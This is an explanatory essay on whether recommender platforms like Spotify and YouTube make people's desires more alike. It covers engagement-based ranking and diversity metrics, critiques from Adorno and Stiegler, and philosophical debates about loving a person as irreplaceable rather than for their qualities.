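# Do digital platforms make people's desires more alike by replacing unique objects with standard substitutes?

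## What does it mean to say that platforms homogenise desire?

Critics who say that digital platforms homogenise desire mean that the platforms lead people to want the same things, and teach them to accept a similar item in place of the particular one they cared about. They have in mind services such as Spotify, YouTube and Amazon, which use software to choose what each visitor sees or hears next. The claim has roots in the philosophy of desire, but much of the evidence on it comes from computer science and economics.

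Suppose a listener opens Spotify to hear an album by one singer. When the album ends, Spotify plays similar songs "so the music never stops", according to its help page *Autoplay tracks*, unless the listener has switched the feature off. Spotify's records would show an extra hour of plays whether the listener liked those songs, put up with them, or had left the room.

### What a recommender system does

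A recommender system is software that predicts what a user will choose and ranks items accordingly. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Etienne Brown (2025) describes four stages in the systems behind social media feeds, using a scheme from the researchers Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation then narrows perhaps millions of items to about 500 that might interest the user. Ranking scores each of these, and re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, for instance by breaking up a run of posts from one creator.

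The score rests mainly on predicted engagement. Engagement is measured use: clicks, plays, watch time, return visits. Brown reproduces a simplified formula, in which Pr stands for the probability that the system assigns to an event:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Under these weights, a one-in-ten chance of a share counts as much as a guaranteed like. Thorburn and colleagues write that "no real platform optimizes solely for engagement" because of negative terms like these.

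The system estimates the probabilities from how similar users responded to similar items. The Knight First Amendment Institute's explanatory essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* ranks past behaviour as the most important signal. Two users count as similar if they engaged with many of the same posts, and two posts count as similar if many of the same users engaged with them. The predictions are weak for any one person. On most platforms, users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are much better in aggregate, and any effect on a whole population would have to come from this aggregate accuracy.

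Music services work similarly. Spotify builds what it calls a "taste profile" from each listener's searches, plays, skips and saves, and combines it with trends among other listeners and features of the music such as genre. A label can also raise a song's chance of being recommended by accepting a commission on some of its streams, under a scheme called Discovery Mode. Spotify says that recommendations should not "just optimise for the next click".

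A company may want contented users who keep coming back, but that aim gives a program no way to choose between two videos for one person at one moment. Companies use engagement instead because every item shown brings an immediate response or none. Engagement also makes money. According to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, session length and return visits represent attention that platforms can sell to advertisers.

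Engagement is therefore a proxy, which a system optimises because nobody can directly measure what it stands for. A proxy can rise even when the thing it stands for does not. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, and misleading thumbnails spread. The company then switched to expected watch time, which is another proxy. This approach is still in use. When the social network X published its feed code in January 2026, PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that the system ranked everything by predicted engagement. The documentation, xAI's *X algorithm*, describes the final score as a weighted combination of those predictions.

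### Four claims in one

The criticism that platforms homogenise desire combines four claims: that platforms optimise a proxy measure, that this changes people's preferences and not only their choices, that different people's preferences grow more alike, and that standard substitutes replace unique objects.

A preference here is what someone wants or likes, while a choice is what they pick from the options they are shown. A singular object is something a person wants as that particular thing, so even an exact copy would not fully replace it. A substitute object is something a platform offers, or a person accepts, in place of a particular object because it shares the relevant qualities.

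The claim about proxy measures is the easiest to establish, since companies publish descriptions of their ranking systems, but it is little evidence that platforms make desires more alike. A service could maximise plays by finding out what each listener already likes and supplying it, without changing anyone's taste.

Choices also don't reveal preferences in any simple way. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy such videos, but the video may only have been eye-catching, the user may have hated it, or a spouse may have started talking. A system that records only behaviour cannot distinguish these cases. Brown takes this point from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that observers cannot infer a person's preferences from actions alone.

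People's choices can become more alike even when their preferences don't change. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) demonstrates this in a simulation. Each simulated user's value for an item is the sum of a personal part and a part that everyone shares. The program draws these values at the start and never changes them. Users don't know an item's value until they consume it, so they guess from similar items they have tried, which keeps them close to what they already know. When a recommender gives them information about the shared part, each user tries a wider range of items and different users consume more of the same ones, although only their beliefs have changed. A simulation can't settle what happens on a real platform, but this one shows that we can't conclude that people want more similar things just because their playlists look more alike.

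Preferences might also change without becoming more alike. A music service could turn one casual listener into a fan of free jazz and another into a fan of sea shanties.

Whether people's desires are alike is also a separate question from whether they would accept substitutes. Ten thousand people may long to hear one singer live and accept nobody else as a replacement, so their desires are very similar even though the object is unique. Two other people may want different kinds of music, but each would accept a substitute because one is content with any ambient track and the other with any bluegrass tune.

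In a recent case, Spotify's recommender offered a substitute for a band, and at least some listeners still wanted the band itself. The Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard left Spotify in July 2025 in protest at its chief executive's investment in a military AI company. An account called King Lizard Wizard then uploaded AI-generated imitations that reused the band's titles and lyrics. Futurism reported that a listener recognised a knockoff after it appeared in Release Radar, Spotify's personalised playlist of new songs. The imitations drew more than 35,000 listeners and stayed up for weeks, according to Relix's *King Gizzard & The Lizard Wizard Respond to AI Clone on Spotify*, or for months, according to The Conversation's *King Gizzard and The Lizard Wizard quit Spotify in protest* (2025). They came down after fans complained. It is unknown how many of the 35,000 noticed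 any difference, and the episode is not evidence either way about whether listeners' tastes were converging.

"Proxy" is a confusing word in this debate because it can refer to a measure, such as watch time standing in for satisfaction, or to an object, such as a soundalike track standing in for a song. It is clearer to call the first a proxy measure and the second a substitute object. A shop assistant who fetches another brand of shoe because the shelf is empty offers a substitute object without using any metric. A video site that ranks by predicted watch time uses a proxy measure, but it substitutes nothing if the top result is the lecture someone searched for. Autoplay can involve both. A similar song adds to the play count just as one by the original singer would, so a system tuned only to plays gains nothing by keeping to that singer. Substitution is still not automatic, since Spotify's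 own first example of a recommendation is more songs by the same artist.

### Measuring how alike people are

Researchers who study convergence mostly work with records of consumption, and they measure three things. Individual diversity is how varied one person's consumption is. Collective diversity is how evenly everyone's combined consumption is spread over the catalogue; its opposite is concentration. User similarity is how much the items consumed by different people overlap.

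For the two kinds of diversity, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, use the Gini coefficient, which economists know as a measure of income inequality. Take every pair of items, find the gap between their play counts, average the gaps and divide by twice the mean play count. With n items, play counts x₁ to xₙ and mean x̄:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The result is 0 when every item has the same number of plays, and it approaches 1 when nearly all plays go to one item in a large catalogue. A high Gini therefore means low diversity. For user similarity they use the Jaccard index, the number of items two people share divided by the number of items that either of them has consumed:

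J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It runs from 0 for two people with nothing in common to 1 for two people with identical sets. Averaging it over all pairs of users gives a figure for the whole platform.

Suppose a music service has ten artists and four listeners. Each listener plays two artists once each, and nobody else plays those two. That makes eight plays and leaves two artists with none. The service then recommends those two artists to everyone, and each listener adds one play of each.

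| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Artists per person | 2 | 4 |
| Overlap of any pair (Jaccard) | 0 | 1/3 |
| Top two artists' share of plays | 25% | 50% |
| Collective Gini, over ten artists | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Individual Gini | 0 | 0 |

Any two listeners now share two of the six artists they play between them, or one third. The two hits get four plays each, which makes eight of the sixteen plays. Each listener plays twice as many artists as before, but the listeners have grown more alike and their plays more concentrated.

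Each person's range can also widen without people's choices becoming more alike. If each listener had added two more artists whom nobody else played (from a larger catalogue), the range per person would still have doubled, but the overlap would have stayed at zero and the top two artists' share would have fallen to 12.5%. Listeners can also become more alike without plays becoming more concentrated. If all four listeners played each of the eight original artists once, the top two would keep their 25% share, but every pair of listeners would match exactly.

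The last row of the table shows a weakness in the individual Gini, which measures how evenly people spread their consumption but not how many different items they consume. It stays at 0 because Barlacchi and colleagues calculate it only over items a person has already consumed, so playing four artists once each scores the same as playing two once each. In their simulation based on listening records from the music site Last.fm, one recommender mostly led users to redistribute their plays among artists they already knew. This lowered the individual Gini, which could be mistaken for a gain in diversity.

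Another weakness of the Gini coefficient is that it doesn't measure how similar the items are. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (2020), Anderson, Maystre and colleagues point out that it gives the same score to someone who splits their time between two Beatles songs and someone who splits it between a funk song and a Gregorian chant. They prefer a measure that represents songs as points in a space and calculates how far apart a listener's songs are.

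Researchers call the pattern in the four-listener example the "diversity paradox", the name used in the title of *The Diversity Paradox revisited*. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reproduced it with all but one of the recommenders it tested. As simulated users accepted more recommendations, each user explored more, but collective diversity fell, by as much as 28% in one case. With the most accurate recommender, collective diversity dipped and then recovered once users followed recommendations all the time. It is harder to tell whether the pattern persists as systems retrain on the choices they have influenced.

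### Driven together or driven apart

For much of the history of recommender systems, the better-known worry was that they would make people less alike. The activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" in 2011 for the idea that personalisation surrounds people with material that suits them, so that they rarely see anything else. Fleder, Hosanagar and Buja (2009), in *Recommender Systems and their Effects on Consumers*, trace the debate back to the 1990s. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein feared for democracy if citizens saw only what they had chosen in advance. Pattie Maes, who built one of the first recommenders, objected that people see a film partly because everyone else is talking about it, and that personalised viewing could take that away. Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab imagined a "Daily Me", a newspaper fitted to one reader, but also a "Daily Us" that would introduce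 readers to subjects they had not known they cared about.

Fleder and colleagues then examined purchases at a music service, comparing customers before and after they began to receive recommendations with customers who never did. The purchases of those who received recommendations became more similar. Part of the rise was what the study calls a "volume effect": people bought more, so their purchases were more likely to overlap. The rest was a "taste effect", a more similar mix of purchases at a given volume. The four listeners showed a volume effect when they doubled their listening and reached an overlap of one third. They would have shown a taste effect if each had replaced one private artist with one shared hit, which would have given every pair the same overlap with no extra listening. "Taste" in this study still refers to what people bought. Fleder and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations,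 by making music easier to find, may reveal preferences better than earlier purchases did, in which case the customers were already more alike than those purchases suggested.

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same records partly because some look at what has changed and others at the differences that remain. After the hits arrive, our four listeners have more artists in common than before, but for any two of them, four of their six artists are still unshared.

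The answer also depends on how researchers define their terms. Some treat a filter bubble as narrow consumption by each person. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) instead defines it as the ratio of the variance in average consumption between people to the variance within each person's consumption. It defines homogenisation as how tightly clustered everyone's consumption is when pooled, measured as one divided by the standard deviation of the pool.

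If musical genres are placed on a scale from 0 to 100, one listener might play songs at 10 and 30, and another at 70 and 90. Their averages are 20 and 80. The variance is 900 between people and 100 within each person, so the filter-bubble ratio (the first divided by the second) is 9. A year later, the first listener might play songs at 28 and 32, and the second at 68 and 72. Their averages are now 40 points apart instead of 60, and the homogenisation measure has risen by more than half. But the variance within each person has fallen to 4, against 400 between them, so the filter-bubble ratio has risen to 100. The two listeners have become both more homogenised and more enclosed, because both measures rise when each person's range narrows.

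## Why do some philosophers say that industry destroys desire by standardising its objects?

Philosophers worried about interchangeable culture long before recommender systems existed. The best-known version of this worry comes from the German philosophers Adorno and Horkheimer (1944), who wrote *The Culture Industry* in American exile, when radio and the Hollywood studios were at their height. They describe films, radio and magazines as a single system that stamps everything with the same pattern. In their drafts they called it "mass culture", but they dropped the phrase because it suggested that the masses had made this culture themselves.

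### The culture industry

Theodor Adorno had already worked out part of the argument for music. His 1941 essay *On Popular Music* calls standardisation the basic feature of hit songs. A chorus ran to thirty-two bars, and its melody stayed within an octave and one note. Songs came in set types, such as the mother song or the lament for a lost girl. Within this framework "every detail is substitutable", so a songwriter could replace the opening of one chorus with that of countless others and the song would make just as much sense. Adorno contrasts this with Beethoven's Seventh Symphony, where one theme in the introduction gets its lyrical character from the music around it and means little by itself.

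Adorno blames imitation for the sameness of the songs. When one did well, songwriters wrote hundreds like it. The large firms that came to control the business then refused to promote anything that broke the pattern. Factory methods can't explain the sameness, since songwriters still worked by hand and an unusual song would have cost no more to write.

Listeners might have resisted if the sameness had been obvious. Adorno argues that it was hidden by pseudo-individualisation, the small differences that make standard goods look like objects of free choice. He thought jazz solos sounded spontaneous, but the harmony and metre left the player few options. Fans took sides between the bands of Benny Goodman and Guy Lombardo, although Adorno considered their material fundamentally identical. Adorno and Horkheimer extend the idea to people, comparing the individuality of film stars to Yale locks,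 which differ from one another by fractions of a millimetre.

The theory allows for different people to receive different products. Adorno and Horkheimer describe research departments that sort consumers by income into red, green and blue areas on a chart, and studios that make A and B films for different publics. "Something is provided for all so that none may escape," they write. This resembles a personalised feed more than one might expect of a text from the 1940s. But they then need a way to tell real variety from fake, and they mostly rely on their own judgement of the works.

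They write more about products than desire, though they do think the industry decides in advance which needs people will feel. They mention a film plot in which an American girl looks for love in Paris, finds the city desolate, and falls for an American boy she could have met at home.

### Desire, drive and disposable objects

Sixty years later the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler put desire at the centre of the argument. In *Suffocated Desire, or How the Cultural Industry Destroys the Individual*, first published in French in June 2004, Stiegler (2011) argues that "only that which is singular is desirable". He means that people desire what seems exceptional to them, something they can't rank against alternatives. A singular thing in this sense can still have adequate copies. A symphony, for example, can be singular even though any good orchestra can play it.

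The claim depends on a distinction between desire and drive, which Stiegler develops from Freud. A drive is a pressure that goes away when it is relieved and then returns. People turn their drives into desire when they bind them to an object and stay with it over time. Stiegler calls this investment. Krzykawski (2022) explains in *Technika i pragnienie w dobie automatyzacji* that the word implies an expectation that the time and energy someone puts into the object will be worthwhile. Someone who wants something to watch before bed may settle for any of fifty programmes, while someone who has loved one film for twenty years goes back to it, argues about it, and expects to find more in it next time. Stiegler would call only the second person's want desire. He adds that the object works as a mirror, because it shows people something singular about themselves that they did not yet know.

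Stiegler's case against broadcasting rests on a theory of memory that he adapts from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. When someone listens to a tune, the note that has just passed stays present in their mind, so they hear a melody rather than separate sounds. Husserl calls this primary retention. What the listener remembers the next day is secondary retention. Stiegler adds tertiary retention, which is memory stored outside the mind, for example in writing or on a record. People retain only part of what they hear, and their earlier memories affect which part, so someone who plays the same recording twice hears it differently the second time. Memory also shapes what people expect to come next, which Husserl calls protention.

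Stiegler then considers what happens when millions of people watch the same programmes at the same hour every day:

1. They store the same memories.
2. Those memories filter what they notice next, so they begin to notice the same things.
3. Their pasts, and with them their expectations, grow alike.

Stiegler calls this hyper-synchronisation. Following the philosopher Gilbert Simondon, he thinks people become individuals by taking up a common inheritance, such as a language or a body of songs, each in their own way and their own time. Simondon calls this process individuation. Stiegler therefore does not object to shared culture as such. He argues that a broadcast schedule supplies the common material but leaves no room for anyone to make it their own.

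The first step is not enough to establish the second. Viewers also have memories of their families, jobs and schools, and on Stiegler's own account those memories filter the programme too. Watching the same television would make people's pasts converge only if television outweighed the rest of their lives, and he does not estimate its relative influence.

Stiegler also argues that industry shortens people's attachment to what they want. In *Pharmacology of Desire*, a lecture from 2010, he uses "psychopower" to mean the techniques that steer consumers' attention and energy towards commodities. Manufacturers need people to want a product and then to tire of it before the next one arrives. In the earlier essay, Stiegler quotes an American advertising agency that in 1955 praised the creation of "distaste for all that is old and out of fashion". Consumers must therefore give up each attachment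 almost as soon as they form it, and Stiegler describes consumerism as "an economy of disposability, that is, of infidelity". He thinks consumerism will eventually undermine itself, because selling depends on desire and desire depends on attachment. Once attachment has gone, only the drives remain, and people satisfy them compulsively and with less and less pleasure.

Hyper-synchronisation, if it happens, would make different people's desires more alike, while disposability would make the things they want easier to swap. Stiegler connects the two by comparing the object of desire to a mirror. He argues that people with identical pasts have nothing singular for an object to reflect, so they can't desire a singular object. This is hard to accept, because ten thousand people who grew up on the same records could still all long for one particular singer.

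Mass production doesn't rule out attachment either. Stiegler himself draws on the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott's idea of the transitional object, such as the blanket or teddy bear that a small child can't sleep without. A factory may have made thousands of identical bears, and the child still wants this one. Stiegler calls such artefacts *pharmaka*, from a Greek word that means both poison and cure, because the same kind of object can support desire or wreck it. If he is right about the bear, then the damage comes less from making objects to a standard than from teaching people to drop them. (Whether anyone can really want a thing as irreplaceable, and not just for its qualities, is a further question.)

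### From broadcasts to personal feeds

Platform users rarely see the same items in the same order, and they don't have to watch at the same hour. If shared programmes gave people shared memories, personal feeds should give them different ones. This is a serious problem for applying the 2004 essay to TikTok or Spotify.

Stiegler had already noticed the change then. Near the end of that essay he calls the "personalisation" of needs the new great delusion, and he mentions services that recommend books chosen by other readers of the same book, and search engines that promote the pages people consult most, which leads still more people to consult them. Such a search engine could make people's reading more alike even if no two people used it at the same moment.

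Stiegler argues in *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society* that digital networks turn their users into a crowd even though they target each one separately. Users record their own behaviour as personal data, which is a new kind of tertiary retention. Algorithms combine one person's data with everyone else's and act on the result almost at once. Stiegler says that digital signals travel about four million times faster than nerve impulses, so the system can shape what people remember and expect before they have had time to deliberate. It no longer needs to gather an audience in front of one programme, because it can "remotely control, one by one, the members of a network". People join a network because others are on it and then adapt to its rules, which produces what he calls an "automated herd effect".

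This explains how a company might influence people without synchronising them, but it doesn't show that the influence makes their desires more alike. A system that steers its users one by one could steer them towards different things, like the music service that turns one listener towards free jazz and another towards sea shanties. Stiegler asserts the herd effect without showing that it outweighs the effect of personalisation. Whether it does depends on how heavily a particular system favours what is already popular, which nobody can determine from a theory of memory.

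He could also reply that marketing turns singular people into what he calls "empty particularities", meaning bundles of traits that a company can compare and sort. Two users with quite different feeds would still be alike in this respect, since the system describes both with the same list of variables. But a description need not change the person it describes, just as a tailor can take the same few measurements of every customer without making their bodies more alike.

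The sociologist Mark Featherstone links Stiegler's later work to Adorno and Horkheimer. In *Apocalypse Now!* (2020), he describes a "techno-pseudo-individual" who feels completely free while a network turns their behaviour into data and makes it predictable. That may be a good reason to object to platforms, but it concerns people's freedom, not whether their desires become more alike. Two people can both be predictable and still want different things, as when one orders curry every Friday and the other orders fish.

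The argument about disposability adapts more easily to platforms, though it fits some better than others. A feed of short videos holds attention by replacing each item with another within seconds, which fits Stiegler's description well. A carmaker in 1955 needed owners to tire of their cars, but a music service does not need listeners to tire of a beloved album, because it can count a hundredth play just as it counts a first play of something new. The company is indifferent to whether listeners stay attached to the album, which is a weaker charge than the one Stiegler brings against consumerism.

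### Older kinds of substitution

Psychoanalysts have long doubted that desire ever had an original object, although Stiegler's account can suggest that it did and that industry then replaced it. Freud wrote in 1905 that finding an object of love is refinding one, because later attachments repeat the infant's earliest. Jacques Lacan went further and held that nobody ever possessed the missing object, which he called the *objet petit a*. Black (2022), in *'Love Thy Social Media!'*, describes it as something that causes desire but that people never meet in reality, so they keep looking for it in one thing after another. On this view, a social media feed exploits an existing restlessness. Each click seems to offer the missing object but fails to provide it, as any other object would have.

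Black illustrates this with the film *Blade Runner 2049*. The hero, K, lives with Joi, an artificial companion he has bought. She gives him the pet name "Jo". He later passes an advertisement in which another Joi calls him by the same name. The name, which had seemed unique to the two of them, turns out to be a feature of the product. Yet the film leaves open whether Joi's last words to K, "I love you", come from her programming or from something more.

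Stiegler accepts much of this, including the idea that desire begins from a lack, which Freud and Lacan called *das Ding* (the Thing). He therefore can't claim that industry took away an object people once had. He can still say that some stand-ins hold people's devotion for decades while others last a week, and that industry favours the short-lived kind. The psychoanalytic view also uses "substitute" in a different sense from the one at issue with platforms. A man may love his wife partly because she reminds him of his mother, but he wouldn't necessarily accept another woman with similar qualities in her place.

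The French critic René Girard offered a different account, in which people learn what to want from one another. In his 1961 book *Deceit, Desire, and the Novel*, he argues that desire involves a person, an object, and a model whose desire the person copies. Don Quixote, for example, wants what he thinks Amadis of Gaul, the perfect knight in the books he reads, would have wanted. When the model is a neighbour instead of a fictional character, the two people may want the same thing and become rivals.

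If Girard is right, people's desires were converging long before platforms existed. Platforms would add to this mainly by making other people's wants more visible, through follower counts and lists of what is trending, which is close to Stiegler's herd effect. But Girard's theory gives little support to the claim that standard substitutes replace unique objects. A rival wants the very thing the model wants, and a similar one that nobody else cares about won't satisfy him. Copied desire could therefore make people's desires more alike while making the objects they want less interchangeable.

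Both accounts are as sweeping as the one they challenge, and neither rules out that platforms have made matters worse. But critics of platforms can't assume that substitution or imitation is new, so they have to show that platforms have increased it.

### What audiences do with what they get

Adorno, Horkheimer and the early Stiegler infer much about audiences from what they receive. Media researchers who asked viewers directly found more variety. In *The Export of Meaning* (1990), Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz showed episodes of the American soap opera *Dallas* to small groups from different communities in Israel and the United States, then asked them to retell the story. Arab and Moroccan Jewish groups tended to recount events in order. Recent immigrants from the Soviet Union talked about the message they thought the producers were pushing, while American and kibbutz groups concentrated on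 the characters' motives. The groups remembered the same programme differently, as one would expect if people interpret what they see in light of their own experience.

This counts against the strong claim that watching the same broadcast makes people think alike. The broadcast might still have influenced all of these groups in some way, for example by making them want a bigger house.

Adorno would not have found such interviews persuasive. While working on a research project on American radio, he disagreed with colleagues about how to treat listeners' responses. According to *Culture Industry, Subjectivity, and Domination*, he regarded the listeners' supposedly spontaneous reactions as preconditioned. His view makes some sense. If a wine merchant has trained his customers' palates, their satisfaction is poor evidence that the wine is good. But it doesn't show that the wine is bad, so a critic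 who thinks so needs other evidence.

Adorno and Horkheimer treat the public's approval as a product of the system, so it can't serve as a defence of the industry. They say that when the public does rebel, its resistance is feeble and was taught by the industry itself. They argue that even Orson Welles's breaches of Hollywood's rules only confirmed those rules. If approval, revolt and originality all support the theory, it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it.

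Stiegler's evidence has a similar weakness. He cites the diary of Richard Durn, who murdered eight councillors in Nanterre in 2002 and had written of needing to do harm to feel alive. He also interprets the French vote against the government in March 2004 as a symptom of ruined desire. He doesn't compare either case with a place or period in which people watched less television, so other explanations are just as plausible.

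Researchers could still test some parts of these theories. They could splice the opening of one hit song's chorus into another hit and ask listeners whether the song still made sense. They could also check whether people with similar viewing habits pick out the same details in a film they have never seen. The results would help assess the claims about interchangeable parts and synchronised memory, but not the larger claim that capitalism is destroying desire.

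### Bown and Chayka

Two recent writers have applied the argument to apps. One is Bown, who argues in *Dream Lovers* that technology is changing what people want from love and sex to suit economic and political agendas. He calls this change the "desirevolution". One of his examples is Replika, a chatbot that learns how a user likes to talk and becomes a personalised friend or romantic partner. In a passage quoted in Commonweal's review, he says that people are becoming "increasingly robotic at the level of desire", though he also thinks the same technology could be creative and empowering. His claim is mainly that software changes what people want, and users who each have a tailored companion need not end up wanting the same thing.

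The journalist Kyle Chayka is more concerned with sameness. His *Filterworld* (2024) argues that algorithmic recommendations now shape culture, down to the neon signs and exposed brick of cafes in Nairobi and Portland. In an extract that Pixel Envy's *'The Tyranny of the Algorithm'* discusses, he recalls that such cafes had matching details, though each seemed to have grown out of its own neighbourhood. Adorno would have recognised this as pseudo-individualisation. The Sydney Review of Books' *everything is somehow alike* reports that Chayka also visited a bookshop that Amazon had stocked using its customer data, and found the selection "curiously homogenous".

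The critic Max Read doubts that these examples show much about the wider population. In *are algorithms making us boring*, he points out that working in a fashionable coffee shop and photographing a holiday in Iceland are habits of one social class, to which he and Chayka both belong. People in that class might have copied one another even without algorithms.

Chayka's most personal example is hearing John Coltrane's long version of "My Favorite Things" on a local radio station while driving at night as a teenager. He says in MPR News' *In 'Filterworld,' only you can save yourself from bad taste* (2024) that he would never have fallen in love with it on Spotify. He doubts that Spotify would recommend such a long track, and its interface would not have told him about Coltrane as the DJ did. The example complicates the older theorists' argument because the song comes from *The Sound of Music*,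 Coltrane turned it into the kind of jazz that Adorno dismissed, and everyone listening to the station that night heard it at the same moment.

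## Can something be wanted as irreplaceable, and not just for its qualities?

If asked why only one teddy bear would do, the child in Winnicott's example would probably list qualities, such as its softness or smell, that another bear could also have. If people only ever want qualities, nobody has ever wanted a singular object, and people lose nothing when they get a good enough substitute.

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem in love between people. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that an adult may come to love someone for their characteristics, but the love doesn't transfer to another person with the same characteristics, or even to one who "scores" higher on them. It also survives changes in the characteristics that started it. Nozick called the question of why love works this way "interesting and puzzling".

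### The case for loving only qualities

Grau's *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* traces doubts about singular attachment back to Plato's *Symposium*, where friends take turns making speeches about love. Aristophanes tells a myth in which people were once round, with four arms and four legs, until Zeus cut them in two. Love is each half's search for the other. Socrates answers with a speech he credits to the priestess Diotima. She points out that people will have their own hands and feet cut off if they think them no good. They don't cling to a thing just because it belongs to them, so they wouldn't seek a missing half unless it were good. She concludes that people love only the good.

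Diotima then says that a lover should begin with one beautiful body, notice the same beauty in others, and become less attached to the first. Next he should learn to value beautiful souls above beautiful bodies, then the beauty of the sciences, and finally the good itself. On this view, people are lovable because they contain some goodness, and anyone with as much goodness would be equally lovable. The scholar Gregory Vlastos thought this was the main flaw in Plato's theory, because everyone is partly mean, ugly or ridiculous, so a love that responds only to goodness is never love for the whole person.

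Blaise Pascal reached a similar conclusion in the *Pensées* without assuming that the qualities people love must be good ones. He argued that if a man loves a woman for her beauty, smallpox could end his love by destroying her beauty without killing her. If people love Pascal for his judgement or his memory, he could lose those and still be himself. He thought nobody could love a soul regardless of its qualities, and concluded that "we never love anyone, but only qualities."

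Pascal considers only two things that a lover might love, a set of qualities or a self that has none. Grau thinks there is a third, the person who has the qualities, and borrows a remark about tables from the philosopher Saul Kripke. A table is a physical object that is wooden and brown. It is neither an abstract list of qualities nor a featureless something behind them. In the same way, a person has qualities without being identical to them. Someone may begin to love a person because of their wit, but the object of that love is the witty person rather than the wit.

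This answers Pascal, but it doesn't make anyone irreplaceable. Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, gives the example of an umbrella. When he goes out in the rain, he values the umbrella in his hand, not the abstract quality of keeping people dry. He would still swap it for any other that worked. So people can value a particular object and still be willing to trade it.

### The duplicate friend

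Grau's main evidence against Pascal is a thought experiment. In it, a close friend of yours is about to move to a planet exactly like Earth, where she will pursue the same plans with the same success. You will never hear from her again. Just before she leaves, someone makes a perfect copy of her, body and mind, and the copy takes over her life here.

Grau expects most people to find this disturbing. Your friend is unharmed and the copy has all her qualities, so if you would still lose something, you must have cared about more than those qualities. For anyone who doubts this, Grau reverses the roles. If you were the one who left, and your friend carried on happily with your copy, you might well wonder whether she had ever loved you.

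If readers react in this way, Pascal was wrong to say that we *never* love anyone. The thought experiment also shows that the attachment doesn't depend on believing that nobody else has the same qualities, because it persists after they learn that a copy exists. Harry Frankfurt made the same point by imagining an exact duplicate of his daughter. He wasn't sure how he would respond, but he would not decide that he had been wrong to love her as he did.

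None of this shows that the attachment is reasonable, and Derek Parfit thought it was not. In *Love and History*, Grau (2010) discusses Parfit's example of Mary Smith, who copies herself with a machine called the Replicator. Parfit argues that a man in love with her ought to love her Replica too, and that if he didn't, it could only be for "one of several bad reasons". He accepts that the man's love should not pass to Mary's identical twin, because the twin wouldn't remember their years together. The Replica would seem to remember all of those years, although it wasn't there for them.

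Grau replies that most people won't want to follow Parfit's reasoning all the way. If it makes no difference whether Mary or her Replica lives on, it should make no difference to you whether you or a replica of you does. Grau thinks that concern for particular people, like concern for oneself, is so basic that it needs no justification, and he calls it nonrational but not irrational. This protects the attachment from Parfit's criticism, but it gives someone who doesn't already feel the attachment no reason to form it. Grau also noted that he knew of no experiments on whether reactions to duplicates vary between cultures.

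The duplicate test has another limit, which Grau illustrates with Jimi Hendrix's guitars. One collector wants the guitar that Hendrix played at Woodstock, while another wants any guitar he played. Both would refuse a perfect copy from a workshop, but the second collector would happily exchange one Hendrix guitar for another. To find out whether someone wants one particular thing, we have to offer them other originals as well as a copy.

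### Four explanations

Kreft (2022), in *Irreplaceability and the Desire-Account of Love*, uses a story about two small children to compare theories of irreplaceability. Ada's parents receive an offer to exchange her for Eva, who has all the qualities they value in Ada and also sleeps better. Ada would go to a good family and never know about the exchange. If the parents accepted because Eva compared well, we would doubt that they loved Ada. But suppose they do love her, accept in a moment of confusion, and then come to their senses. Kreft argues that they would feel a personal loss that outsiders would not, and would feel guilty towards Ada for having treated her as replaceable, even though she came to no harm. Kreft thinks a theory of love should explain both feelings.

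One explanation, from Robert Kraut, is that love becomes attached to a particular person through past events, much as a proper name does. He drew on Kripke's work on names. The word "stapler" applies to anything that fits the description of a stapler, but the name "Lisa" became attached to one woman through a series of past events, and it doesn't pass to someone else who happens to be just like her. Kraut also wrote that "every love has its limits," so he didn't think love would survive every change.

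Kraut's comparison describes the attachment well but does little to explain why people form it. Grau adds that two people who love each other share a history that neither can have with anyone else. Niko Kolodny argues that to love someone is to value one's relationship with them. Kreft objects that if the relationship matters because it is of a valuable type, then another of the same type should make up for losing it. Parents who lose a child and later have another may have an equally valuable relationship with the second, but it doesn't cancel the loss of the first. Kolodny could answer that the parents valued that particular relationship and not only its type, but he would then need to explain why a relationship can't be replaced, which is the same puzzle as why a person can't be.

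Frankfurt explained irreplaceability by the lover's own commitment, and held that love is a matter of the will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) quotes his view that caring about someone has less to do with feelings or opinions than with "more or less stable motivational structures". Ada's parents have made her wellbeing one of their final ends, something they pursue for its own sake, and they don't need to judge her better than other children to do so. Someone who wants a thing only as a means will take whatever works as well, but Frankfurt thought that a person we love as an end has no equivalent.

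Kreft accepts that this explains the parents' loss. But if they agreed to the exchange, they would have acted against their own ends, and it is hard to see why that should make them feel guilty towards Ada. Valuing something as an end also doesn't necessarily make it irreplaceable. Grau mentions Christine Korsgaard's example of an ornate frying pan. Its owner might value it for its own sake and still be content with another just as ornate.

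David Velleman explains this by saying that love involves seeing someone as a person, and that every person is an end in themselves whom nobody else can replace. This accounts for the guilt. But everybody is irreplaceable in this sense, so it doesn't explain why Ada's parents would grieve for her in a way that other people would not. Kreft compares Velleman's distinction between loving and respecting someone to the difference between seeing a car crash and reading about it, but she says a bereaved lover is more like someone who was in the car.

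Kreft herself proposes that love is a desire for someone as a person, or more exactly, a desire for what she calls "deep conversation", in which two people try to understand each other's basic beliefs and aims and to develop them together, with no end date. The conversation needn't involve words, so looking at a beetle in the grass with a small child can count. Losing Ada injures her parents because they want this from her. They also believe it would be wrong to treat her as replaceable, because they want it from her as a person.

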